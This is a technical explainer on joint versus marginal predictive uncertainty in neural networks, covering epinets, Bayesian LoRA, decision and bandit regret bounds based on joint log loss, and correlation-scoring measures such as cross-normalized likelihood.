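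The theorem is a check that the idea is sound, but it covers little of what people use epinets for. It assumes a linear function, numerical labels, Gaussian noise and known variances. It also depends on perturbed labels, whereas the main classification experiments used the plain log loss. In a nonlinear network, nothing guarantees that the leftover part of the prior has the right size. On the Testbed, Osband and colleagues found that joint predictions became worse when either the scale of the prior or the penalty on large weights was too high or too low.

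### Epistemic and Bayesian neural networks

Osband and colleagues call any network that takes an epistemic index an epistemic neural network. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights of a base network. Every Bayesian neural network can be written as an epistemic one, because a program can always generate the random weights from a random index $z$. Running the base network with these weights gives the same joint predictions as drawing the weights directly.

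The reverse does not hold. Let the base network be $\theta^\top x$. The epistemic network $\theta^\top x + bz$, with $b \neq 0$, adds the same random amount $bz$ at every input. At $x = 0$ the base network outputs zero for every $\theta$, so no distribution over $\theta$ can reproduce this. The result depends on the base network, since adding an intercept to it would make the example Bayesian. The theorem shows that a designer can add uncertainty to a network without having to express it through that network's own weights, which is what an epinet does.

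### Pretrained and language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied these constructions to many kinds of models. *E-PINNs* (2025) adds an epinet to networks that learn to satisfy physical equations. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) attaches one to the last hidden layer of BERT, an older language model, to help choose which texts people should label. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one in learning to act from a fixed record of past behavior. The epinet's prior part leads to more cautious choices in situations the record rarely covers.

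Numerical labels need one more ingredient. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) combines an epinet with a separate output for the noise in the labels, so that a predicted value is

$$\mu(x,z) + \sigma(x)\,\epsilon.$$

For a joint prediction, every input in a batch must share the same random $z$, which represents ignorance about the function, but each label needs its own random $\epsilon$. If the labels also shared $\epsilon$, ordinary noise would look like a common cause affecting them all.

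*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest of these models, a reward model that predicts which of two answers from a language model a person would prefer. It is built on Gemma, a Google language model with nine billion parameters. Gemma's last layer has one small network attached for the main estimate, along with 100 frozen random networks as priors and 100 trainable networks. These additions increase the number of parameters by well under 5%. The index is a whole number from 0 to 100, where 0 selects the main estimate and any other number adds the matching prior and trainable networks to it. Gemma's own parameters change when the main estimate is trained and stay frozen while the 100 trainable networks learn.

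This design uses the shared draw whenever it compares two answers. For each index, the model scores both answers and converts the difference into a probability that one is preferred to the other. Asghari and colleagues then ask for feedback on the pair whose probability varies most across the 100 particles. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." If a particle scores one way of saying "positive" too high, it will score the other too high as well, so the error cancels in the difference. If each answer had a separate draw, the error would not cancel, and the model would look uncertain about two answers that mean the same thing.

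Other work puts the uncertainty into low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common way to adjust a large model by training relatively few numbers. LoRA leaves a weight matrix frozen and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, together called an adapter. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. As *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) explains, a Bayesian version learns a distribution over adapters and averages the predictions from several draws. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) makes both thin matrices random and uses a flexible transformation to allow distributions more complex than a simple Gaussian. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) uses the Laplace method on the adapter weights, which gives the scores at each input an explicit Gaussian distribution.

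These methods can give joint predictions, but their usual formulas are for one input at a time. Drawing an adapter once and applying it to a whole batch would give a proper joint prediction. *BaLoRA* (2026) instead computes the distribution of an adapted layer's output and samples the output directly, which is faster than sampling weights. If a program does this separately for each input, the inputs no longer share a function, and the result is again the product of marginals. The same happens with the Laplace version if the program samples the scores at each input without the covariances between inputs.

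After training, a temperature setting can sharpen or soften the predicted probabilities. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* applies it after averaging the probabilities over the draws. That works for marginal predictions, but a joint prediction needs the adjustment within each draw, before the probabilities for the different inputs are multiplied together. Osband and colleagues rescaled the scores of their ImageNet epinet within each draw, and the joint log loss improved more than the marginal log loss.

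For language models, the number of passes is often the main obstacle. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) avoids repeated passes through a large model by using several smaller ones, for example models with three billion parameters in place of one with eight billion. It estimates the large model's uncertainty from how much the small models differ from one another and from the large one. This takes much less computation, but a joint prediction would also require each small model to represent one plausible version of the large model for every input in the batch.

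## The case for joint log loss: good decisions depend on it

The DeepMind group argues for joint log loss because people use predictions to make decisions. A forecast of several labels usually informs a choice, such as which films to recommend or which option to try first, and the right choice can depend on how the labels are related. In *From Predictions to Decisions* (first posted in 2021, revised in 2022), Wen and colleagues claim that accurate marginal predictions are not enough for a broad class of decisions, but that a sufficiently low joint log loss is enough for any decision whose payoff depends only on the labels that the joint prediction covers.

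On this view, it matters little whether a method counts as Bayesian, because its score depends only on its predictions. At a finite order, the joint KL loss stays finite, and researchers can estimate the joint log loss from labelled data. If they instead compared a model's distribution over functions directly with the exact posterior, the divergence could be infinite. For example, an ensemble of ten networks puts all its probability on ten functions, while the exact posterior may spread over infinitely many. Wen and colleagues note that, under certain technical conditions, the joint KL loss approaches this direct comparison as the order grows.

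### Choosing two films

In Wen and colleagues' simplest example, a recommendation system picks two of four films for a new customer and succeeds if the customer likes at least one. There are two types of customer, equally common, and the system does not know which type it faces. The chance that the customer likes each film is:

| Customer | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
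| First type | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Second type | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Type unknown | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

These figures come from a logistic model, and the ones and zeros are rounded. For example, a customer of the first type likes film 1 with probability 0.99995. The bottom row shows the marginal predictions, which are exactly right.

If the system multiplies the marginals, the chance that the customer dislikes both film 3 and film 4 comes out at about 0.38 × 0.38, or 0.15, so that pair appears to succeed 85% of the time. Films 1 and 2 appear to succeed only 75% of the time. In fact every customer is almost certain to like one of films 1 and 2, while either type of customer has a 13% chance of disliking both film 3 and film 4. The full comparison of pairs is worse still for the product of marginals:

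| Films recommended | Success according to the product of marginals | True success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.75 | Above 0.999 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 4, or 2 and 3 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 4 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The best pair comes last in the middle column. A pair picked at random would succeed 85% of the time, so a system that multiplies perfect marginal predictions does only two percentage points better than random choice.

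Wen and colleagues admit that the example labours a fairly obvious point. Less obviously, the labels depend on each other only because we don't know the customer's type, just as the flips of the coin that always lands the same way depend on each other only because we don't know which way it lands.

The best choice also depends on the goal. If the goal were to maximize the expected number of films the customer likes, films 3 and 4 would be better, with an expected 1.23 liked films compared with 1 for films 1 and 2. Marginal predictions would be enough to make that choice.

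### Perfect marginals and random choices

In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues prove a theorem about this kind of failure. For any number of labels, they construct a decision problem in which someone who multiplies perfect marginal predictions would do no better than by choosing at random.

Two labels are enough to see the proof. Let each label be 1 or −1, with equal probability, and let the two always match. An action is a pair of guesses $a_1$ and $a_2$, each 1 or −1, and its reward is

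$$r(a, y) = 1 - \Big(\frac{a_1y_1 + a_2y_2}{2}\Big)^2.$$

The product $a_1y_1$ is 1 if the first guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, and $a_2y_2$ is the same for the second guess. The reward is therefore 1 if exactly one guess is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.

The product of marginals gives each of the four combinations of labels a probability of 0.25. For any pair of guesses, exactly one is right in two of the four combinations. All four actions therefore have an expected reward of 0.5 under this prediction, and the decision-maker has no reason to prefer any of them. But the labels always match, so two different guesses always earn 1 and two identical guesses earn 0. Choosing at random among the four actions earns 0.5 on average, half the maximum reward.

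In the same construction, the lost reward shrinks as the number of labels grows. Under the product of marginals, every action has an expected reward of $1 - 1/\tau$ for an even number $\tau$ of labels. A random choice earns that much on average, while the best action earns 1. The gap is 0.5 for two labels, 0.1 for ten and 0.01 for a hundred.

A small change to the two-label problem makes choosing by the product of marginals worse than guessing at random. Suppose that when exactly one guess is right, different guesses earn 0.99 and identical guesses earn 1. Under the product of marginals, identical guesses have the higher expected reward, 0.5 against 0.495. But the labels always match, so identical guesses are both right or both wrong and earn nothing.

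The theorem proves that such problems exist, but not how common they are, and its reward function was built to make marginal predictions useless. Some decisions need only marginals, as the count of liked films showed. The theorem also concerns a decision-maker who multiplies marginals, so it does not show how often two real models with similar marginal scores differ in their joint scores. Wang, Sun and Grosse hold that in practice the marginal scores almost entirely determine the joint ones, and Wen and colleagues disagree.

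### What a low joint loss guarantees

The positive result covers every decision problem with rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\bar P$ be the posterior predictive and $\hat P$ the model's joint prediction. The expected reward of an action $a$ is

$$V(a) = \sum_y \bar P(y)\, r(a,y) \quad\text{or}\quad \hat V(a) = \sum_y \hat P(y)\, r(a,y),$$

depending on which prediction one uses. Someone who relies on the model picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest $\hat V$. An ideal reasoner with the same data would pick the action $a^*$ with the highest $V$. The shortfall from using the model splits into three parts:

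$$V(a^*) - V(\hat a) = \big[V(a^*) - \hat V(a^*)\big] + \big[\hat V(a^*) - \hat V(\hat a)\big] + \big[\hat V(\hat a) - V(\hat a)\big].$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat a$ has the highest $\hat V$. Each of the other two is the model's error about the value of a single action. With rewards between 0 and 1, that error is largest if the action pays 1 on exactly those combinations of labels where one distribution gives more probability than the other, and 0 elsewhere. It then equals the total variation distance,

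$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \big|\bar P(y) - \hat P(y)\big|,$$

which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The shortfall is thus at most $2\delta$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits this distance in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\delta \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar P \,\|\, \hat P)}.$$

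Doubling both sides gives the theorem:

$$V(a^*) - V(\hat a) \le \sqrt{2\, d_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar P \,\|\, \hat P)}.$$

The result also holds on average over training sets and test inputs, since the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average. The average divergence is the joint KL loss. (The printed proof by Wen and colleagues limits only the first of the two errors, and does so more loosely. Limiting both by the total variation distance, as here, gives the same final constant.)

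A joint KL loss of 0.02 nats therefore guarantees a decision whose expected reward is within 0.2 of the best achievable, and a loss of 0.005 nats guarantees one within 0.1. Halving the possible shortfall requires cutting the loss to a quarter. At 0.5 nats the limit reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, so it no longer guarantees anything about the decision.

The half-nat limit is strict because it applies to all the labels together. The joint loss is the sum of the errors in predicting each label given the ones before it. For the theorem to guarantee anything, the average error per label must stay below 0.05 nats at order 10 and 0.005 nats at order 100.

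In the film example, the product of marginals has a joint KL loss of about 0.75 nats over the four films. The theorem therefore limits the shortfall only to 1.22, which is more than the largest possible reward, while the actual shortfall is 0.13. The bound can be much looser than this. If a model gives probability zero to a combination of labels whose true probability is one in a thousand, and spreads that probability over the other combinations, its joint KL loss is infinite. But the total variation distance is 0.001, so the shortfall is at most 0.002 for any decision.

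A lower joint loss also doesn't always mean a better decision. A model that is right about films 1 and 2 but treats films 3 and 4 as independent, with a 1% chance each that the customer likes them, has a joint KL loss of about 4.4 nats. That is nearly six times the loss of the product of marginals, yet the model picks the best pair. The theorem limits the harm from prediction errors across all decisions at once, so someone with one particular decision in mind may learn more by simulating that decision.

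The theorem also needs the loss measured against the posterior predictive, but *The Neural Testbed* reports scores measured against the true label process, which makes them higher by an unknown amount. Putting such a score into the formula would at best give a limit that is too high. These scores give no limit, since even the best of the paper's seven methods scored 0.95 nats at order 10.

Differences between the scores are more useful, because the unknown amount cancels. An ordinary single network scored 1.37 nats, 0.42 more than the best method. Its loss against the posterior predictive must therefore be at least about 0.42 nats, which leaves little or no guarantee.

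The theorem limits how much a decision-maker loses relative to someone who reasons perfectly from the same data and a given prior. If that prior describes the world poorly, a model can closely match the posterior predictive and still lead to bad decisions.

### Choosing while learning

Joint predictions matter more when each choice also determines what the agent will learn. In the standard model of this situation, the multi-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses among $K$ actions, or arms, with unknown chances of paying out, and sees only the outcome of the arm it pulls. Its regret is how much less reward it earns than it would by always pulling the best arm.

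Wen and colleagues extend the two-coin problem to $K$ arms. All but one pay 1 with a known probability of 0.5. The remaining arm is uncertain: it either always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal probability. As with the two coins, the best plan is to start with the uncertain arm and keep pulling it only if it pays 1. But the marginal prediction is 0.5 for every arm, so an agent that has only marginal predictions can find the uncertain arm only by luck. Pulling the other arms does not help, since their outcomes leave all the marginal predictions at 0.5.

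With 100 arms, an agent that breaks ties at random pulls an average of 99 uninformative arms before it finds the informative one. If the informative arm always gives a reward, each of those pulls adds 0.5 to the regret, for a total of 49.5. If it never does, the only regret is the 0.5 from the pull that reveals this. The expected regret is the average of the two, or 25. An agent that knows which arm is informative has an expected regret of 0.25. Trying the arms in turn rather than at random would cut the 25 roughly in half, but the regret would still grow in proportion to the number of arms. With a joint prediction for two pulls of the same arm, an agent can identify the informative one immediately.

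To show that good joint predictions are also sufficient, Wen and colleagues adapt Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. In its usual form, the agent draws one plausible set of payout rates from its posterior distribution and pulls the arm that is best according to that draw. An arm that might be excellent therefore gets some pulls, and an arm that is almost certainly poor gets very few. Their version replaces the posterior distribution with a model that can generate imaginary outcomes. At each step, the agent does the following:

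1. Generate $\tau$ imaginary rounds from the model's joint prediction, each with an outcome of 0 or 1 for every arm.
2. Treat these rounds as data, and draw a set of payout rates from the posterior distribution that the prior and the imaginary rounds imply.
3. Pull the arm with the highest rate in that draw.
4. Update the model with the real outcome.

The imaginary rounds must come from a joint prediction. If the model generated each round independently from its marginals, the informative arm would give a reward in about half of the imaginary rounds, just like the other arms. Under a correct joint prediction, it would give a reward in all of them or none.

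Suppose that at every step the model's joint prediction for the $\tau$ rounds has an expected divergence of at most $\epsilon$ from the correct one, given everything the agent has seen. The total regret over $T$ steps is then at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}KT\ln K} \;+\; \frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}}\,T \;+\; \sqrt{2\epsilon}\,T.$$

The first term is the known regret bound for exact Thompson sampling. An agent using this method can expect to lose much reward only on steps where it also learns something about which arm to pull. It can learn at most $\ln K$ nats about that, so the losses cannot continue at the same rate. The term grows with the square root of $T$, so its contribution to the average regret per step shrinks toward zero.

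The second term comes from imagining only a finite number of rounds, since even perfect predictions of $\tau$ outcomes leave some doubt about the payout rates behind them. The expected error for each arm is at most $1/\sqrt{2\tau}$, and the proof adds up these errors over the $K$ arms. The third term comes from errors in the model, which change the probability of pulling each arm. It has the same form as in the theorem about single decisions because both come from Pinsker's inequality.

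With 10 arms and 10,000 steps, the first term is about 339, or 0.03 per step. The other two are much harder to keep small. At $\tau = 10$, the second term alone is 2.2 per step, which is more than the agent could lose. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 5,000 imaginary rounds, and the third term reaches 0.1 only if the joint prediction for all 50,000 outcomes in those rounds is within 0.005 nats of correct. Wen and colleagues say it is enough to predict a number of steps ahead proportional to $K$. That holds for a fixed $\epsilon$, but keeping the second term at a fixed level requires the number of rounds to grow with the square of $K$.

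The second step of the algorithm can also require a lot of computation. Wen and colleagues conjecture that an agent could instead use each arm's average over the imaginary rounds and get a similar guarantee, but they leave the proof to later work.

### Later regret bounds

A more basic problem is that the guarantee assumes the model is accurate at every step, given a history that the agent's own choices have produced. Training a model well on past data may not ensure this. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, and add that the earlier result covers only outcomes of 0 or 1. They instead train a model on many past bandit problems to predict each arm's next outcome from its earlier ones. To choose an arm, the agent generates the missing outcomes one at a time, feeding each back into the model, and pulls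 the arm with the highest resulting average.

Let $\Delta$ be the model's excess log loss on a complete sequence of $T$ outcomes from one arm, compared with the best prediction available to someone who knows how such problems arise but not which one has come up. If the arms are independent and the order of each arm's outcomes does not matter, the average regret per step is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{2T}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{2}\,\Delta}.$$

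The training loss covers one outcome at a time, but each prediction uses the earlier outcomes. By the chain rule of probability, the losses over a sequence add up to its joint log loss. The bound of Cai and colleagues is therefore another argument for joint log loss. It has the advantage that researchers can measure the loss on past problems before the agent makes any choices.

This guarantee holds however the agent chooses, because the divergence over all outcomes equals the divergence over those seen so far plus the expected divergence over the rest. Neither part can be negative, so the divergence over the remaining outcomes, averaged over the histories that a given way of choosing produces, is never more than the total.

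In *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to problems in which the agent sees information, such as a user's characteristics, before each choice. The earlier proof does not carry over directly, because an arm's missing outcomes are no longer exchangeable once the agent has seen the information that goes with them. Their proof for this setting uses techniques from Wen and colleagues. They also tested what joint generation adds by using the same trained model in several ways, on artificial problems and on simulated news recommendations with 10 articles and 500 choices. Generating whole sequences gave lower regret than three rules that used only the prediction for the next outcome: always taking the arm with the best prediction, doing so 90% of the time and otherwise choosing at random, and choosing arms with probabilities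 that rise with their predicted rewards. Because every method used the same model, better marginal predictions cannot explain the difference.

These newer guarantees are no easier to satisfy numerically. With 10 arms, the second term in Cai and colleagues' bound stays below 1 only if $\Delta$ is below 0.2 nats for the entire sequence, which may contain hundreds of outcomes. Agents can evidently do well without meeting this standard.

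More data usually corrects a bad starting belief, but in a bandit problem it may not. Thompson sampling pulls an arm with the probability that the arm is best according to the model. If the model wrongly puts that probability below $1/T$, the agent can expect to pull the arm less than once in $T$ steps, and so may never see the outcomes that would correct the error. Cai and colleagues give an example in which a small error in the prior keeps the regret per step constant, however long the problem lasts. A persistent penalty for inaccurate joint predictions is therefore unavoidable in general and not just a weakness of the proofs, although the formulas may overstate its size.

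### Learners that cannot keep their data

The last of Wen and colleagues' arguments applies even to someone who cares only about marginal predictions. In their setting, a learner receives examples one at a time and predicts each label before seeing it. Its score is the sum of its marginal KL losses. After each example, it updates its internal state, such as a network's weights, using only the current state and the new example. Ordinary gradient descent training works this way when it makes a single pass through the data.

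Let $D_t$ be the first $t$ examples, $\theta_t$ the learner's state after them, and $\epsilon$ its total marginal KL loss on the labels from then until time $T$. The theorem is that

$$I(Y_{t+1:T};\, \theta_t \mid X_{t:T-1}) \;\ge\; I(Y_{t+1:T};\, D_t \mid X_{t:T-1}) - \epsilon,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $Y_{t+1:T}$ are the future labels and $X_{t:T-1}$ are their inputs. The state must retain all the information in the past data about the future labels taken together, except for at most $\epsilon$ nats.

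Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land the same way. A learner reads an inscription that reveals which kind it is, but not which way the second kind lands. The learner stores only its prediction for the next flip, which is a 0.5 probability of heads in either case. This is the best possible prediction for the first flip. If that flip is heads, the probability of heads on the second is 0.5 for the fair coin and 1 for the other, but the learner no longer knows which coin it has. Its best prediction is 0.75, which makes its expected log loss higher than if it had remembered the inscription, by 0.14 nats for the fair coin and 0.29 nats for the other. The average increase is 0.22 nats, which equals the information the inscription gave about the two flips.

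The proof applies the same logic one label at a time. It starts with the divergence between two joint predictions of the future labels, one based on all the past data and one based only on the learner's state. The chain rule splits this into a divergence for the next label and a divergence for all the later ones. The learner's next state depends only on its current state and the new example, so it can't contain more information about the later labels than those two together. Repeating this step until time $T$ shows that the information missing from the state is at most the sum of the marginal losses.

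The result does not apply to a learner that stores its data and retrains from scratch when needed, unless the stored data counts as part of its state, in which case the condition holds automatically. Wen and colleagues also conclude that an incremental learner must be able to generate accurate joint predictions, which goes slightly further than the theorem. The theorem requires the state to contain the information, but not in a form that the network can turn into a joint prediction with its weights fixed.

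Someone could still get a joint prediction from the learner by copying it, recording the copy's prediction for the first label, updating the copy as if a particular label had occurred, and continuing to the next input. Multiplying the recorded probabilities gives the joint prediction, and if the updates involve no randomness, its joint KL loss equals the learner's total marginal loss. This requires a training update for every label in every combination to be evaluated, whereas an ensemble or an epinet gives a joint prediction without further training.

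## The case for scoring correlations separately

In *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (2020), Wang, Sun and Grosse object to joint log loss because it combines errors about each label taken alone (marginal errors) with errors about how the labels depend on each other. They argue that the marginal errors are usually so much larger that the joint loss adds little to the marginal loss, and they propose scoring the dependence separately.

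They study regression, where the labels are numbers. They score the predictive correlation, which is the correlation between a model's uncertain function values at two inputs. Suppose a model predicts the prices of two neighboring houses. If its uncertainty is mostly about the street, its predictions are probably both too high or both too low, and the predictive correlation is close to 1. If its uncertainty is mostly about the condition of each house, the correlation is close to 0. For an ensemble, a program can compute the correlation between the particles' predictions for one house and their predictions for the other.

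### Why marginal errors dominate

For Gaussian predictions, the joint log loss splits exactly into a marginal part and a dependence part. Let $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ be the mean and standard deviation that the model predicts for label $t$, let $z_t = (y_t-\mu_t)/\sigma_t$ be the standardized error, and let $C$ be the matrix of correlations between the labels. Then

$$-\ln \hat p(y) = \sum_t \Big[\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma_t^2) + \tfrac12 z_t^2\Big] + \tfrac12 \ln\det C + \tfrac12 z^\top (C^{-1}-I)\,z.$$

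The sum over $t$ is the total marginal loss, and correlations affect only the last two terms. With two labels whose true correlation is $\rho$, a model that gets everything right has an expected loss $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$ nats lower than a model with the same marginals that assumes independence. The last column of this table gives the number of pairs that a researcher would need before the average gain reached twice its standard error:

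| True correlation | Gain from getting it right (nats) | Pairs needed to detect the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | About 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | About 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | About 5 |

Small errors in the marginals lower a model's joint score as much as ignoring a weak correlation does. If a model's mean for one label is off by a tenth of a standard deviation, it loses 0.005 nats, the same as if it ignored a correlation of 0.1. If its standard deviation is 10% too wide, it loses 0.0085 nats per label. The joint score could therefore rank two models with slightly different marginals in the wrong order, even if one has much better correlations.

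Noise in the labels makes the problem worse. If the function values at two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, but half of each label's variance is independent noise, the labels have a correlation of only 0.45. The gain from predicting the correlation correctly then falls from 0.83 nats to 0.11.

Wang and colleagues' second objection is that randomly chosen inputs are nearly uncorrelated, so most batches have correlations no stronger than those in the top row of the table. When they compared the joint and marginal scores of real models, the marginal scores almost entirely determined the joint ones.

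*Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning, and Active Sampling* (2022), by Kirsch, Kossen and Gal, expresses this objection in terms of total correlation, the sum of the labels' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. Total correlation is negligible in a random batch, so a joint score measures almost nothing beyond what scoring each label separately does.

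Larger batches weaken the first objection somewhat, because the effects of small correlations add up. With ten labels and a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, using the correct correlation matrix adds 0.15 nats to the joint score, while making all ten standard deviations 10% too wide subtracts 0.085. But one very large batch is a poor substitute for many small ones. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) points out that the joint score of a whole test set is a single, very noisy estimate of how well a model would predict other sets of the same size.

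### Three measures of predictive correlations

**Metacorrelation** is the most direct of Wang and colleagues' measures, but it requires a known true model. A researcher generates artificial data and computes the predictive correlation for pairs of inputs under both the true model and the model being tested. The metacorrelation is the correlation between the two resulting lists.

Metacorrelation ignores errors of scale. If the true correlations are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the model gives 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05, its metacorrelation is 1. Yet for the most strongly correlated pair, the model misses 0.46 of the 0.83 nats that the correct correlation would gain over assuming independence.

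**Transductive active learning** tests the correlations by using them. In active learning, a model chooses which inputs people should label next. The simplest rule is to pick the input with the most uncertain prediction. In the transductive version, the model knows the test inputs (though not their labels) and picks the training inputs that should most improve its predictions there. For Gaussian predictions, a label that has a correlation of $\rho$ with a test value provides

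$$-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$$

nats of information about it. This is the same expression as before, because the value of a correct correlation is exactly the information that one number carries about the other.

Suppose one candidate has a predictive variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.1 with the test value, while another has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The simple rule picks the first candidate, whose label would reduce the variance of the test value by 1%. The transductive rule picks the second, whose label would reduce it by 64%. If the model's correlations were poor, the transductive rule would pick less useful labels, and test error would fall more slowly.

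Wang and colleagues found that transductive active learning made better use of the models' uncertainty than ordinary active learning did. They recommend it as a benchmark, but consider it too computationally demanding and indirect to guide work on new methods. Each round of labelling requires more training, and the final error depends both on how well the model chose which inputs to label and on how well it learned from the labels.

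In Gaussian-process regression, the predictive covariance depends on the inputs but not on their labels, as the general formula in *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025) shows. If the prior covariances and the noise variance are fixed, a researcher can therefore calculate how much any set of new training inputs would reduce the uncertainty before their labels arrive. A neural network's features and correlations usually change during training, so the network has to recompute them.

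**Cross-normalized log-likelihood**, or XLL, needs neither a true model nor repeated training. It gives every model the same marginals, which come from a reference model, and takes only the correlations from the model under test:

$$\mathrm{XLL}(M) = \sum_{b} \ln \mathcal N\big(y_b;\ \mu_{\mathrm{ref}},\ S_{\mathrm{ref}}\, C_M\, S_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $y_b$ holds the labels of batch $b$, $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ holds the reference model's means, $S_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a diagonal matrix of its standard deviations, and $C_M$ is the correlation matrix from model $M$. A higher score is better. The marginal part is identical for all models, so it cancels in comparisons between them.

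To deal with the second objection, Wang and colleagues compute XLL on batches of five highly correlated test inputs. Getting the correlations right adds 3.8 nats if every pair in a batch has a correlation of 0.9, compared with 0.04 nats if every pair has a correlation of 0.1.

However, a model that predicted strong correlations between all inputs, even unrelated ones, could score well on these batches. Metacorrelation would expose the mistake, and so would active learning, since the model would rate every candidate label as about equally useful.

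### How much depends on the reference model

Forecasting research has a close parallel to XLL. A copula describes how several quantities depend on one another, apart from their marginal distributions. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) combines a score for the marginals with a score for the copula, because no marginal score can identify the correlations. *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?* (2024) shows that a copula forecast can be judged on its own only if the marginals are given and fixed. In that case, any strictly proper score works, meaning any score whose expected value is best only for the true distribution.

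XLL fixes the marginals, but on real data these are estimates from a reference model, and errors in them can reward the wrong correlations. Suppose two labels are independent, and the reference model's mean is one standard deviation too low for both. Both labels then tend to be above their predicted means, as if they were correlated. A model that assigns them a correlation of 0.36 would score 0.19 nats higher on average than one that assigns the correct value of zero. A good reference model is therefore essential, and a ranking is more convincing if it stays the same with several references.

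XLL also treats the predictions as Gaussian, so it can miss other forms of dependence. For example, three equally plausible functions might have the values −1, 0 and 1 at one input and 1, 0 and 1 at another. The correlation is zero, although the first value determines the second. A joint log loss computed from the functions themselves would give the model credit for this dependence, but XLL would treat the two values as independent.

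### The experiments

Wang and colleagues first tested the measures on artificial data, for which they knew the correct correlations. According to their public code, *predictive correlation benchmark*, the data came from a Gaussian process that matches an infinitely wide Bayesian network with one hidden layer. Metacorrelation had a correlation of 0.762 with performance at transductive active learning. A straight-line relationship would account for about 58% of the variation in that performance. This is good evidence that the correlations matter for the task, though other factors matter too.

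They then used eight regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers often use for small-scale tests. Nobody knows the true correlations there, so metacorrelation was unavailable. These are the mean ranks by cross-normalized likelihood, where lower is better:

| Method | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) | 1.82 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.91 |
| Gaussian process | 2.02 |
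| Functional Bayesian neural network | 2.28 |
| Noisy natural gradient | 3.88 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 4.36 |
| Dropout | 4.73 |

HMC is a form of MCMC that uses gradients to move through the space of weights. A functional Bayesian neural network is a variational method that compares its distribution with a prior over functions instead of weights. Noisy natural gradient is also variational, but learns a distribution over weights by adding noise to a standard type of optimizer.

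The seven figures add up to 21, so the ranks evidently run from 0 to 6 rather than from 1 to 7. On average, about two of the six other methods beat a deep ensemble. The four leading methods are within half a rank of each other, and the next is 1.6 ranks behind them. With only eight datasets, the order within the leading group means little, but the gap below it is stronger evidence of a real difference. The ranking also varied by dataset, as dropout came last overall but did well on Naval, a dataset about ship propulsion. Ranks also hide the size of the differences, so the table can't show how much worse a user's results would be with dropout.

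The deep ensemble's high position conflicts with *The Neural Testbed*, where an ordinary ensemble was hardly better at joint predictions than a single network.

### The reply from Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues reply that a low joint KL loss guarantees good decisions, while a low marginal loss does not. They add that joint log loss applies to classification as well as regression, whereas Wang and colleagues designed their measure for regression.

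XLL has no such guarantee, because it discards each model's own marginals. Two models with identical correlations get the same XLL even if one overestimates every house price by a million dollars. Using XLL to choose a model for making decisions therefore requires checking the marginals separately.

But the guarantee does not resolve the complaint that joint loss is insensitive to correlations. Under the guarantee, a joint loss close to zero is enough, and a model can achieve that only if both its marginals and its correlations are nearly right. When the loss is higher, the guarantee does not identify which part is wrong, and for some decisions that matters a great deal. Suppose a buyer wants to know which of two houses is worth more, and the model's uncertainty about each value has a variance of 1. The difference in value has a variance of 2 if the errors are independent, but only 0.2 if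 their correlation is 0.9. A buyer who ignored that correlation would overstate the variance tenfold, yet a moderate improvement in the marginals could hide this mistake in the joint loss.

Marginal scores do not determine joint scores, as Osband and colleagues show in *The Neural Testbed*. A single network and an ensemble with prior functions both had a marginal KL loss of 0.129 nats, but at order 10 the single network's joint loss was 1.367 nats and the ensemble's was 1.015 nats. The difference of 0.35 nats must come almost entirely from dependence between labels.

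These results do not refute what Wang and colleagues observed on their own data. Osband and colleagues tuned every method on a combination of marginal and joint loss, and all the methods had similar marginals. Their inputs also had only two dimensions, so random points were often close enough to be related. The two groups largely agree on the second objection. Osband and colleagues later proved that small random batches can be nearly useless for detecting dependence, and introduced dyadic sampling, which builds a batch by sampling repeatedly from two randomly chosen inputs.

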